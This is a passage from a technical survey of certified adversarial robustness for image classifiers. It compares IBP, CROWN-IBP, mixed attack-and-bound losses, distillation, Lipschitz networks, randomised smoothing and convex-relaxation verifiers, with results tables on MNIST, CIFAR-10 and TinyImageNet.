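Mangal and colleagues proved that a cascade's certified label can change within the perturbation set, even if each network's certificate is valid. Suppose the input is a single number and ε = 1. The first network outputs "cat" below 0 and "dog" above it, and the second outputs "cat" everywhere. At 0.5, the first network cannot certify its output because its decision boundary is too close. The second certifies "cat", so the cascade returns "cat" with a certificate. But at 1.2, which is 0.7 away, the first network certifies "dog",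 so the cascade returns "dog". The second network's certificate does not guarantee that the cascade will use that network at nearby inputs.

Mangal and colleagues then built an attack that uses PGD to look for inputs at which a different network in the cascade takes over and gives another label. The table compares the published errors with the error under this attack on the released cascades. In these rows, the claimed certified errors of the released cascades differ from the published ones by up to four percentage points.

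| Dataset and ε | Networks in the cascade | Clean error | Claimed certified error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 3.13 | 3.13 | 82.49 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | large | 3.18 | 3.42 | 86.73 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | small | 39.35 | 39.35 | 49.87 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | large | 36.08 | 38.84 | 41.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | residual | 35.93 | 36.41 | not tested |

Wong and colleagues also used 50 projections to train these cascades, but did not report the total training time. Each additional network requires another training run, though on fewer examples. The cascades that Mangal and colleagues tested contained two to seven networks.

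The attack did much less damage on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, but it gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error. Mangal and colleagues could not test the cascade behind the 36.4% because its released version contained only one network. But its certificates follow the same invalid rule, so neither the 36.4% for CIFAR-10 nor the 3.1% for MNIST is a proven bound. The best bounds from single networks are 46.1% for CIFAR-10 and 3.7% for MNIST.

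A vote among several networks can still produce a valid certificate. Mangal and colleagues certify the winning class only if its certified votes outnumber the certified votes for any other class plus all uncertified votes. The uncertified networks then cannot change the result, even if they all switch to the same other class. However, Mangal and colleagues found it difficult to improve on single networks this way with realistic data.

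### The scale reached by 2026

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, reports an average certified error of 35.6% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, more than ten points below the single-network figure of 46.1%. Measured against the invalid figure of 36.4%, the improvement would appear to be only 0.8 points. Clean error at the same ε fell from 31.7% to 18.4%. At ε = 8/255, certified error fell from 78.2% to 65.0%. Part of the improvement comes from verifying the finished network by branch and bound, which De Palma runs for up to ten minutes per image.

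These gains did not come from larger networks. Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2020), in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, used interval bounds, which take less computation, to train DenseNet-100, a network with 99 layers and about 967,000 units, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They could verify only 21.9% of the test images, almost the same share as Wong and colleagues had certified with a residual network one ninth the size. De Palma's main experiments use a seven-layer convolutional network trained with a combination of attacks and interval bounds.

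Datasets have grown more than networks. De Palma trained on a version of ImageNet with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Each image has 12,288 input values, about a twelfth as many as a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. Training took about four days on one graphics processor, and verification took about twelve days. At ε = 1/255, the network classified 28.6% of clean test images correctly, and De Palma could certify 14.1%.

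## Choosing which bound to train on

Wong and Kolter judged in 2018 that bounds computed layer by layer, such as intervals, are typically many orders of magnitude worse than theirs. Yet researchers have since trained most of the best certified networks on interval bounds, alone or combined with attacks.

### Training on intervals

Gowal and colleagues and Mirman and colleagues both trained networks on interval bounds in 2018. The method is now usually called interval bound propagation, or IBP. It describes the values entering a layer by their midpoints m and half-widths r, starting with m = x and r = ε for every pixel. A layer with weights W and constants b turns these into

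$$m'=Wm+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Each pre-activation then lies between m′ − r′ and m′ + r′. Since a ReLU never falls as its input rises, applying it to both ends gives the range of its output, and the next layer starts from there. The whole calculation takes about twice as much work as running the network normally, however many pixels or unstable units there are.

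In the three-class network at ε = 1, both pre-activations lie in [−2, 2], so both hidden outputs lie in [0, 2]. The margin over A is 3.5 − z₁ − z₂, and its IBP lower bound is 3.5 − 2 − 2 = −0.5. The margin over B is 2.5 + z₁ − z₂, and its IBP lower bound is 2.5 + 0 − 2 = 0.5.

| | Margin over A | Margin over B | Loss | Certifies for ε below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True worst case | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.604 | 1.25 |
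| Linear program | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.794 | 1.17 |
| IBP | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.180 | 0.875 |

IBP does worst on the margin over A because it allows both hidden units to output 2 at once, even though the first outputs 2 only at the input (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1).

The two bounds also improve under different changes to the network. Adding 2 to both hidden pre-activations and 4 to the constant in the margin over A made the linear program exact, because both units were then always on. The same change raises the IBP loss from 1.180 to 1.964, because the hidden outputs now range over [0, 4] instead of [0, 2] and IBP ignores that they vary together. The linear program benefits from units that are always on or always off, while IBP benefits mainly from units that are always off.

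IBP training can also adjust a network's weights so that effects rarely cancel, and the intervals then overestimate little. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites evidence that IBP training brings interval bounds closer to the true ranges and that training on other relaxations does not. Wong and Kolter compared the bounds on a random network, so their comparison was a poor guide to how IBP would perform on a network trained with it.

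As in linear-program training, ε has to rise gradually. Gowal and colleagues raised it over hundreds of passes through the data and used the loss

$$\kappa\,L_{\text{clean}}+(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{IBP}},$$

lowering κ from 1 to 0 along the way. The network therefore learned to classify clean images before it had to satisfy the bound.

IBP's advantage over linear-program training was clearest at large ε. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the residual network Wong and colleagues trained in 2018 had 21.8% certified accuracy and 28.7% clean accuracy. Shi and colleagues reached 35.0% and 48.9% with IBP in 2021. At ε = 2/255, IBP's certified accuracy was 52.9%, slightly below the 2018 residual network's 53.9%. The architectures and training schedules differed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the bound.

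### Why looser bounds can train better

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared relaxations under matched conditions. They measured tightness on an MNIST network with ordinary training by plotting the share of images that each relaxation certified as ε increased. A larger area under this curve means a tighter relaxation. They then trained new networks with each relaxation and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it, using ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for SVHN and CIFAR-10. The last three columns show certified accuracy in per cent for their convolutional networks.

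| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN with IBP ranges | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| Fixed-slope dual | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2 | 23.4 | out of memory |

The fixed-slope dual is Wong and Kolter's bound. hBox treats stable units exactly and falls back on the interval [0, u] for unstable ones.

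The loosest relaxation gave the best result on all three datasets, which is why researchers speak of a paradox. With a perfect optimiser it could not happen for a relaxation that is always tighter. Let CR(θ, ε, r) be the share of examples that relaxation r certifies for a network with weights θ. Jovanović and colleagues prove that if r₁ is strictly tighter than r₂, then

$$\max_\theta \mathrm{CR}(\theta,\varepsilon,r_1)\;\ge\;\max_\theta \mathrm{CR}(\theta,\varepsilon,r_2).$$

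With the weights that are best for r₂, r₁ certifies every example that r₂ does, so the best network for r₁ is at least as good.

The theorem applies to few of the pairs in the table, because most of these relaxations are tighter only on typical networks. For example, the fixed-slope dual sometimes gives a hidden unit a worse lower bound than interval arithmetic does. The most informative comparison is between hBox and IBP, because hBox is always tighter. On the MNIST network trained with IBP, hBox would certify at least the 86.8% of images that IBP does. Training with hBox reached only 83.7%, so gradient descent did not find the best network for hBox.

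Jovanović and colleagues attribute this failure to two properties of the training loss. The first is continuity. CROWN's adaptive rule sets the slope of a ReLU's lower line to either 0 or 1, so a tiny change in a weight can switch it. Suppose we add a small number s to the first pre-activation in the three-class network. As s rises past 0, CROWN's slope switches from 0 to 1, and its bound on the margin over B drops from 0.5 to about −0.5. The gradient on either side does not reflect this drop. With hBox, the bound jumps when an unstable unit becomes always on and the bound switches from an interval to the exact relation.

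The second property is sensitivity, which is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If we move the first-layer weights by an amount δ in a fixed direction, IBP's bounds change piecewise linearly. The fixed-slope dual multiplies by u/(u − ℓ) at each unstable unit, and both u and ℓ depend on δ. Adding many such fractions gives a ratio of polynomials whose degree can grow very quickly with depth. For a network with two hidden layers and 100 units in every layer, Jovanović and colleagues' formula gives an upper limit of 60,000 on the degree, while for IBP the degree is 1. A function of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

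One experiment tested the effect of continuity by deliberately loosening IBP's bounds. One version widened every range by 1 on each side before each ReLU. Another widened the ranges by a varying amount of up to 1, which made it tighter than the first but introduced jumps. On MNIST, certified accuracy was 80.0% for the continuous version, 81.8% for the second version with few jumps, and 57.0% with very many. Tighter bounds therefore improved certified accuracy only when there were few jumps.

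The evidence for sensitivity is less direct. The degree is an upper limit that ignores the size of the coefficients, so it doesn't show how rough the loss is in practice, but Jovanović and colleagues did observe strong nonlinearity early in training with the fixed-slope dual. They also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but none of their modifications outperformed IBP. For example, always using the line z ≥ a for unstable units stops CROWN's slopes from switching but causes a new jump where u = 0. All these experiments used large ε, so they don't show how strong the paradox is at small ε, where the 2018 results were about level.

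Lee and colleagues (2021) also related the success of a bound to the smoothness of its loss, but Jovanović and colleagues object that this theory assumes a form of continuity that hBox and CROWN lack. Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that networks certifiable with IBP can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, and later work found that tighter relaxations allow networks with greater representational power. Tight relaxations could therefore still be worth training on if the optimisation problem were solved.

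Balauca and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this with Gaussian smoothing, which replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over small random changes to them. In the example with s, the average bound falls gradually from 0.5 to −0.5 instead of jumping, so its gradient reflects the drop before the weights reach it. However, De Palma's table of the best published results includes no network trained this way.

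### CROWN-IBP

Zhang and colleagues (2020) combined the two kinds of bound in CROWN-IBP. It bounds the hidden units with intervals, which avoids most of the computation in Wong and Kolter's method, and uses CROWN's backward pass only for the final margins. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* reduced the computation further by bounding the loss directly, without a separate bound for each wrong class.

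As ε rises during training, CROWN-IBP moves from the CROWN bound to the plain IBP bound. The CROWN bound is tighter, which helps at the start, when intervals are too loose to be informative. The IBP bound used later is smoother. Jovanović and colleagues say this schedule often outperforms IBP alone, even though keeping the CROWN bound throughout reached only 75.4% on MNIST in their experiment.

The best schedule depends on ε. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched over the CROWN bound's weight at the end of training. On CIFAR-10, higher final weights worked better at ε = 2/255, but at 8/255 the weight had to be almost zero. Tighter bounds seem to remain useful in training when the perturbation set is small.

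### Mixing attacks with bounds

Both IBP and CROWN-IBP lower clean accuracy considerably. Adversarial training lowers it less, but produces networks that verifiers can rarely certify. The leading methods now combine adversarial training with IBP. They train on a loss between the loss under an attack, which underestimates the true worst case, and the IBP bound, which overestimates it.

- **SABR** uses PGD to find a damaging input, then computes interval bounds over a small box near that input instead of the whole perturbation set. The size of the box controls the mixture.
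- **MTL-IBP** takes a weighted average of the two losses, with weight α on the IBP loss and 1 − α on the attack loss.
- **CC-IBP** averages the margins first and then computes the loss.

If m(x_adv) stands for the margins at the input that the attack found, and J_IBP for the interval bounds on the margins, the CC-IBP loss is

$$L_{\text{CC}}(\alpha)=L\big(-[(1-\alpha)\,m(x_{\text{adv}})+\alpha\,J_{\text{IBP}}],\;y\big).$$

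In the three-class network at ε = 1, the worst input is (1, −1), with margins of 1.5 and 0.5. The interval bounds on these margins are −0.5 and 0.5. With α = 0.5, CC-IBP averages the margins with their bounds to get 0.5 and 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.794. MTL-IBP instead averages the corresponding losses, 0.604 and 1.180, to get 0.892. For SABR with a box half as wide as the perturbation set, the box that reaches (1, −1) has x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and 0. The interval bounds over that box are 0.5 and 0.5, so the loss is again 0.794. The linear program gives the same loss, but its loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The other three losses can be lower than the worst-case loss if the attack misses the worst input.

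The mixed loss gives no guarantee during training, but the final certificates are still valid because they come from a separate verifier, usually one that uses branch and bound. Training only has to produce a network that this verifier can certify.

De Palma calls such losses expressive if they rise continuously from the attack loss to the IBP loss as α goes from 0 to 1. The best α varies greatly with ε. For CC-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma used α = 0.01 at ε = 2/255 and α = 0.5 at ε = 8/255. Even a weight of 0.01 can matter, because interval margins in a deep network may be far below zero. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues found that reducing the IBP weight in their mixed loss steadily raised clean accuracy. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply as the weight shrank further.

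### What changes when every method is well tuned

A new method's reported lead depends partly on how carefully its developers tuned it and its competitors. CTBench, a library and benchmark that Mao and colleagues published in 2025, implemented the methods in one codebase and searched systematically over their settings. The older methods' results improved, and much of the apparent progress at large ε disappeared. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, MTL-IBP certified 35.41% of test images and plain IBP certified 35.28%.

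However, CTBench tuned for certified accuracy, which sometimes reduced clean accuracy substantially. Kaulen and colleagues argue that a single pair of figures per method is not enough to rank methods that trade one accuracy for the other. They looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks for which neither accuracy can improve without the other getting worse. For each method and benchmark, they ran three searches of 100 training runs, all with the same seven-layer convolutional network. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent. For Kaulen and colleagues' results, it shows the network they selected for comparison with CTBench.

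| Method | Source | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | CTBench | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| IBP | Kaulen | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | CTBench | 67.6 / 57.1 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 28.4 / 22.1 |
| CROWN-IBP | Kaulen | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | CTBench | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
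| SABR | Kaulen | 80.2 / 64.4 | 56.1 / 34.3 | 42.1 / 27.4 |
| MTL-IBP | CTBench | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

At small ε, the mixed losses clearly outperform the older methods. SABR generally gives the best clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the best certified accuracy. At 8/255, the combined front includes networks from all four methods, and the differences are modest. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, well-tuned IBP certified 94.0% of images, slightly more than either mixed loss.

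Some of the improvement in the older methods came from restoring Gowal and colleagues' gradual move from clean loss to IBP loss, which later researchers had dropped. Kaulen and colleagues found that this transition was important for both IBP and CROWN-IBP. The best IBP networks often kept some weight on the clean loss until the end of training.

All the figures in the table probably overestimate accuracy on new images, because both teams tuned on the test set, as is common in this field. When Kaulen and colleagues instead tuned on a held-out part of the CIFAR-10 training data, every method had a worse front at ε = 2/255. Tuning on the test set does not invalidate the certificates for individual test images.

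### Learning from a network that nobody can certify

De Palma (2026) reduced the drop in clean accuracy with CC-Dist, a method that uses knowledge distillation, in which one network is trained to imitate another. The teacher, a network with ordinary adversarial training, is accurate and resists attacks but is very hard to certify. The student has the same architecture and is trained on the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty on the difference between its features (the values that enter the last layer) and the teacher's. The penalty compares the teacher's features on the clean image with a mixture of the student's features under attack and their interval bounds.

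Melis and colleagues proposed a simpler version called AD-CERT. Its student learns to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean version, while a separate IBP loss makes the student certifiable. The table again shows clean and certified accuracy in per cent, and the first two rows are averages over six training runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
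|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP, no teacher | 79.83 / 63.51 | 54.13 / 34.89 | 41.31 / 26.45 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

The teacher improved both clean and certified accuracy at small ε. At ε = 8/255, it raised clean accuracy by about one point, while certified accuracy changed by less than the variation between runs. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, AD-CERT had a certified error of 1.5%, compared with 5.8% for Wong and Kolter (2018).

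It is less clear which kind of distillation is better. When Melis and colleagues trained networks with both methods in one setup at ε = 2/255, AD-CERT reached 65.2% certified accuracy and CC-Dist 59.8%. But they used the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and De Palma had reported 64.6% for a CC-Dist network. Careful tuning may also provide much of the benefit of a teacher. Kaulen and colleagues found a SABR network, trained without a teacher, with 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy at ε = 2/255, close to CC-Dist. Their MTL-IBP network for TinyImageNet reached 30.7% certified accuracy, more than either distillation method.

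De Palma's comparison of teachers and students shows how much certification still reduces accuracy. Attacked accuracy is the share of images that stay correctly classified under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | teacher | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | student | 81.55 | 70.71 | 64.4 |
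| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | teacher | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | student | 55.13 | 36.80 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | teacher | 47.18 | 34.17 | 17.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | student | 43.78 | 32.30 | 32.6 |

The certified column covers only the first 500 test images because branch and bound takes so long on the teachers. This is why the TinyImageNet student's certified accuracy can appear higher than its attacked accuracy.

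On the full test set, the average gap between attacked and certified accuracy for CC-Dist was 6.2 points at ε = 2/255 and 1.4 points at 8/255. At the larger ε, even a perfect verifier could therefore raise certified accuracy by at most about 1.4 points, and any larger gain would have to come from a more robust network. The same architecture can do better against attacks, since the teacher had almost 5 points more attacked accuracy, as well as 23 points more clean accuracy.

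### Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing

Two other approaches avoid relaxations. The first limits how fast the network's output can change. In a network that is 1-Lipschitz for the ℓ∞ distance, changing every pixel by at most ε changes each logit by at most ε, so no margin can fall by more than 2ε. An image whose clean margins all exceed 2ε is therefore certified after one ordinary run of the network. It is hard to design layers that satisfy this limit and still learn well.

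SortNet, the best of these architectures for ℓ∞ perturbations, has the highest certified accuracy in De Palma's comparison for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, at 40.39%. This is almost five points higher than the best ReLU network, with a similar clean accuracy of 54.84%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this ε. For smaller perturbations, SortNet does much worse than networks trained with the mixed losses, certifying 56.94% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 18.18% of TinyImageNet images at 1/255. Other Lipschitz networks are very effective for ℓ2 perturbations.

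The second approach, randomised smoothing, runs the network on many copies of the image, each with different Gaussian noise added, and returns the class predicted most often. If that class wins a large enough share of the votes, no change to the image within a certain ℓ2 distance can alter the result. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works for larger networks than relaxations can handle. However, every prediction requires many runs of the network, and the guarantee covers the result of the vote rather than the network's prediction on a single image. The guarantee also holds only with high probability, because the vote shares are estimates.

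Smoothing is also a poor fit for the ℓ∞ set. The corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε in n dimensions lie at an ℓ2 distance of ε√n from its centre. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input values, covering ε = 8/255 requires an ℓ2 certificate of radius 1.74, and an ℓ2 ball of that size also contains many changes that the ℓ∞ attacker cannot make.

### Which method to use

For ReLU networks under ℓ∞ perturbations, the choice of bound depends mostly on the size of ε. At 1/255 or 2/255 on photographs, a mixed loss with a small α is the best starting point. SABR is preferable for clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP or AD-CERT for certified accuracy. An adversarially trained teacher is worth adding if there is time to train one. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, carefully tuned plain IBP is almost as good as the newer methods, and SortNet is better than all of them if its architecture is acceptable. On MNIST, IBP is enough.

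This advice assumes a strong verifier. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and certified them using CROWN without branch and bound. IBP and CROWN-IBP reached 53.2% and 54.0% certified accuracy, ahead of MTL-IBP at 50.1% and SABR at 46.3%. With full verification, the original publications reported about 63% for both MTL-IBP and SABR. If only a quick check is practical, an older method or a larger α may therefore certify more inputs, though with lower clean accuracy. At 8/255 the choice of verifier made much less difference.

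Full verification can be run with a shorter time limit than is customary. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds per image to 100, the Pareto fronts stayed the same, and the total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds. They found that cutting the number of training runs in the search did more harm, so spare computing time is better used for tuning than for longer verification. Even 100 seconds per image is far too slow for a system that must certify each input as it arrives. Such a system would need a Lipschitz network or one trained for certification with intervals.

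The choice can also depend on the network. CROWN ran out of memory when Jovanović and colleagues tried to train a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, whereas IBP can handle much larger networks. IBP loses its advantage when the network can't be retrained, because its intervals are useful mainly on networks trained to keep them narrow. A network that is already fixed therefore needs the tightest bounds the verifier can compute with the time and memory available.

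## Certifying the trained network and measuring the gap

A trained network needs checking only once per input, so a verifier can take from seconds to hours on one image and use a tighter bound than the training loss does.

### Spending effort where it is needed

Most test images are easy to settle, by either a successful attack or a quick proof. It therefore makes sense to start with the cheapest tests:

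1. Run the network on the clean images. Every misclassified image counts as an error.
2. Attack the others with PGD from several random starts. Every successful attack adds an error.
3. Compute a cheap bound, such as the dual, on every margin of the remaining images. An image has a certificate if all its bounds are positive.
4. Apply stronger verifiers to the images still undecided, but only to the margins whose bounds are not yet positive.

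The error rate after step 2 is a lower bound on the error rate that permitted attacks can cause. The certified error is the share of images without a certificate at the end.

Different verifiers can supply the proofs for different margins of the same image. This avoids the mistake in Wong and colleagues' cascades because all the verifiers check the same network.

Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, measured how much time such a sequence saves. Their strongest verifier, a semidefinite program, took an average of 329 minutes per image on an MNIST network with 500 hidden units. Running it only on images that a linear bound had failed to certify reduced the average to 168 minutes. Moving to stronger verifiers separately for each wrong class, and adding a method of intermediate speed between the two, reduced it to 45 minutes.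 Certified accuracy was 86.15% in all three cases. Some of the saving comes from abandoning an image as soon as the last verifier fails on one margin, since the image then can't be certified.

### How tight the dual is

The dual bound J can be lower than the linear program's minimum q, which can itself be lower than the true worst margin p. Salman and colleagues measured both gaps. They computed J by Wong and Kolter's method, then solved the linear program exactly, including the smaller programs that give each hidden unit's ℓ and u. To find the true error, they used a mixed-integer solver, which is exact but was limited to one hour. Where it ran out of time, the table gives a range. All the networks have two hidden layers of 100 units, and the figures are errors on MNIST in per cent.

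| Training | ε | PGD | True error | Exact linear program | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dual | 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |
| dual | 0.2 | 33.85 | 36.33 | 37.50 | 41.67 |
| dual | 0.3 | 57.29 | 59.85 | 60.17 | 66.85 |
| adversarial | 0.03 | 4.17 | 4.18 to 5.78 | 10.04 | 13.40 |
| adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25 to 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06 | 10.16 to 13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
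| ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37 | 20.43 to 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |

On networks trained with the dual, the dual bound overstates the true error by 4 to 7 percentage points. On the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, the bound is at least 37 points too high. Solving the linear program exactly removes only about 10 of those points, so most of the gap there comes from the triangle relaxation.

The dual-trained network at ε = 0.3 shows the opposite pattern. The exact program's bound is within 0.32 points of the true error, so nearly all the looseness comes from the dual's fixed slopes and wider ranges. But this network misclassifies 39% of clean digits, so a better certificate for it has little practical value.

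The mixed-integer solver finished within its time limit on the dual-trained networks but not on the others. Training on the dual therefore makes exact verification easier too, probably because it leaves few unstable units.

Salman and colleagues found that the smallest ε at which PGD succeeded was up to 5 times the largest certified ε on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times as large for every kind of training. Solving the linear program exactly barely narrowed these gaps. PGD may have missed smaller successful perturbations, so the relaxation may not account for the whole gap. The comparison used only ten images from each dataset, yet the two experiments took more than 22 years of processor time.

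### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues explain these results with a limit they call the convex relaxation barrier. If a method encloses each ReLU's graph in a separate convex set, each set must contain the triangle, which is the smallest such set for given ℓ and u. The method's relaxation therefore contains every feasible point of the triangle program, so its minimum cannot be higher than the triangle program's.

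The same argument applies to the smaller problems that provide ℓ and u. Even the best multipliers only reach the program's minimum, so the barrier limits how well the dual, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly can certify a given network, however well they choose their slopes. It does not limit training in the same way, since training with looser interval bounds often produces better networks.

A verifier must use information that the triangles leave out to get past the barrier. It can use the separate inputs to a unit, relate several units to each other, or split unstable units into cases. The three-class network is a useful test if the constant in the margin over A is lowered to 2.5, which makes the margin 2.5 − z₁ − z₂. At ε = 1, the true minimum of this margin is 0.5, but the linear program gives −0.5 and so cannot certify the image.

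### Better inequalities for a single unit

The triangle limits a unit's output using only its pre-activation, although different inputs can give the same pre-activation. In the test network, a₁ = x₁ + x₂ is 0 at the input (1, −1), where the triangle allows z₁ to reach 1. But z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ holds throughout the perturbation set. If the unit is on, z₁ = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 1 + x₂. If it is off, z₁ = 0, and 1 + x₂ is never negative. At (1, −1), this inequality forces z₁ to be 0.

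The same reasoning gives z₁ ≤ 1 + x₁. The triangle's upper side, 1 + a₁/2, is the average of these two limits, so the pair is stronger. For the other unit, the inequalities are z₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ and z₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and z₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ gives

$$z_1+z_2\le 2,$$

so the margin is at least 0.5, its true minimum. Each inequality involves only one ReLU, yet together they certify the image.

Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, derived all such inequalities for a unit whose inputs vary independently. Let the unit have inputs xᵢ between Lᵢ and Uᵢ, positive weights wᵢ and constant b. For a negative weight, the two ends of the range change places. For any set I of inputs, let s(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at their lowest and the others at their highest. Choose I and one further input h such that s(I) ≥ 0 but adding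 h to I makes s negative. The unit's output y then satisfies

$$y\le\sum_{i\in I}w_i(x_i-L_i)+\frac{s(I)}{U_h-L_h}(x_h-L_h).$$

Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ wᵀx + b, these inequalities define the smallest convex set that contains the unit's inputs and output. A unit with 100 inputs can have about 5 × 10³⁰ of them, but the verifier does not have to list them all. For any proposed solution, it can find the inequality that the solution violates most in time proportional to the number of inputs.

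Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this. OptC2V solves the triangle program, adds the most violated inequality for each earlier unit and solves it again, for three rounds. FastC2V replaces some of the upper lines in a CROWN-style backward pass with the new inequalities and doesn't use an LP solver. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method verified, with the average seconds per image in brackets. A label such as 6×100 means 6 layers of 100 units each.

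| Method | MNIST 6×100, ε = 0.026 | MNIST 9×200, ε = 0.015 | MNIST large convolutional, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10 small convolutional, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7) | 259 (5.6) | 652 (7.4) | 359 (2.8) |
| FastC2V | 279 (8.7) | 392 (57) | 691 (16) | 390 (15) |
| Triangle program | 201 (51) | 307 (2,825) | 743 (25) | 373 (38) |
| OptC2V | 429 (137) | 528 (3,451) | 771 (102) | 398 (105) |
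| kPoly | 441 | 506 | 736 | 399 |
| No attack found | 842 | 911 | 831 | 482 |

With better inequalities, FastC2V verified more images than the triangle program on six of the seven networks, and on 9×200 it took a fiftieth of the time. The exception was the large convolutional network, the only one with certified training. OptC2V left 60 images undecided on that network but 383 on 9×200, so better inequalities do not make up for training that ignores certification.

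### Relaxing several units together

The kPoly method in the table comes from Singh and colleagues, whose worked example showed how separate triangles can fail. It bounds the outputs of a small group of units in the same layer jointly. In the test network, a₁ + a₂ = 2x₁ is at most 2 and neither unit can output more than 2, so a joint relaxation can include the constraint z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues report that kPoly's published times range from 40 seconds to 8 minutes per image, though on different hardware. Their own inequalities don't relate units in the same layer, so a verifier could combine them with kPoly.

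Semidefinite relaxations relate units through products of their values. Three conditions describe a ReLU exactly:

$$z\ge0,\qquad z\ge a,\qquad z(z-a)=0.$$

Like their first relaxation, Raghunathan and colleagues' later one from 2018 treats the products in the last condition as entries of a positive semidefinite matrix. On the test network, it gives a margin of at least 2.5 − (1 + √2), or about 0.09, which is just enough for a certificate.

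The matrix has a row for every input and hidden unit, so the program soon requires a great deal of computation. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, tested three ways of reducing it. All three replace the large matrix with smaller ones, each covering two neighbouring layers. Two of them solve a separate program for each wrong class, one with extra inequalities and one without.

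The new method handles all wrong classes in one program. It gives each wrong class j a variable βⱼ that is 1 for the class with the smallest margin and 0 for the others, and minimises the true class's logit minus the β-weighted sum of the wrong classes' logits. A semidefinite program can represent the product of βⱼ and a logit as a matrix entry, which a linear program cannot do. The method also removes units that are always on by substituting their linear formulas.

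The table gives the number of images certified out of those classified correctly, and the average time per image. All the networks had adversarial training.

| Method | MNIST 9×100, ε = 0.026 | MNIST 9×200, ε = 0.015 | CIFAR-100, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program per class | 41 of 96, 9 minutes | 56 of 100, 15 minutes | 20 hours for a single image |
| The same with extra inequalities | 41 of 96, 62 minutes | 56 of 100, 3.4 hours | 26 hours for a single image |
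| One program for all classes | 25 of 96, 98 minutes | 71 of 100, 84 minutes | 121 of 139, 35 minutes |

With ten classes, the combined program is slower than the simplest method and gives mixed results. It becomes worthwhile with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, where the other two methods took most of a day or longer for one image.

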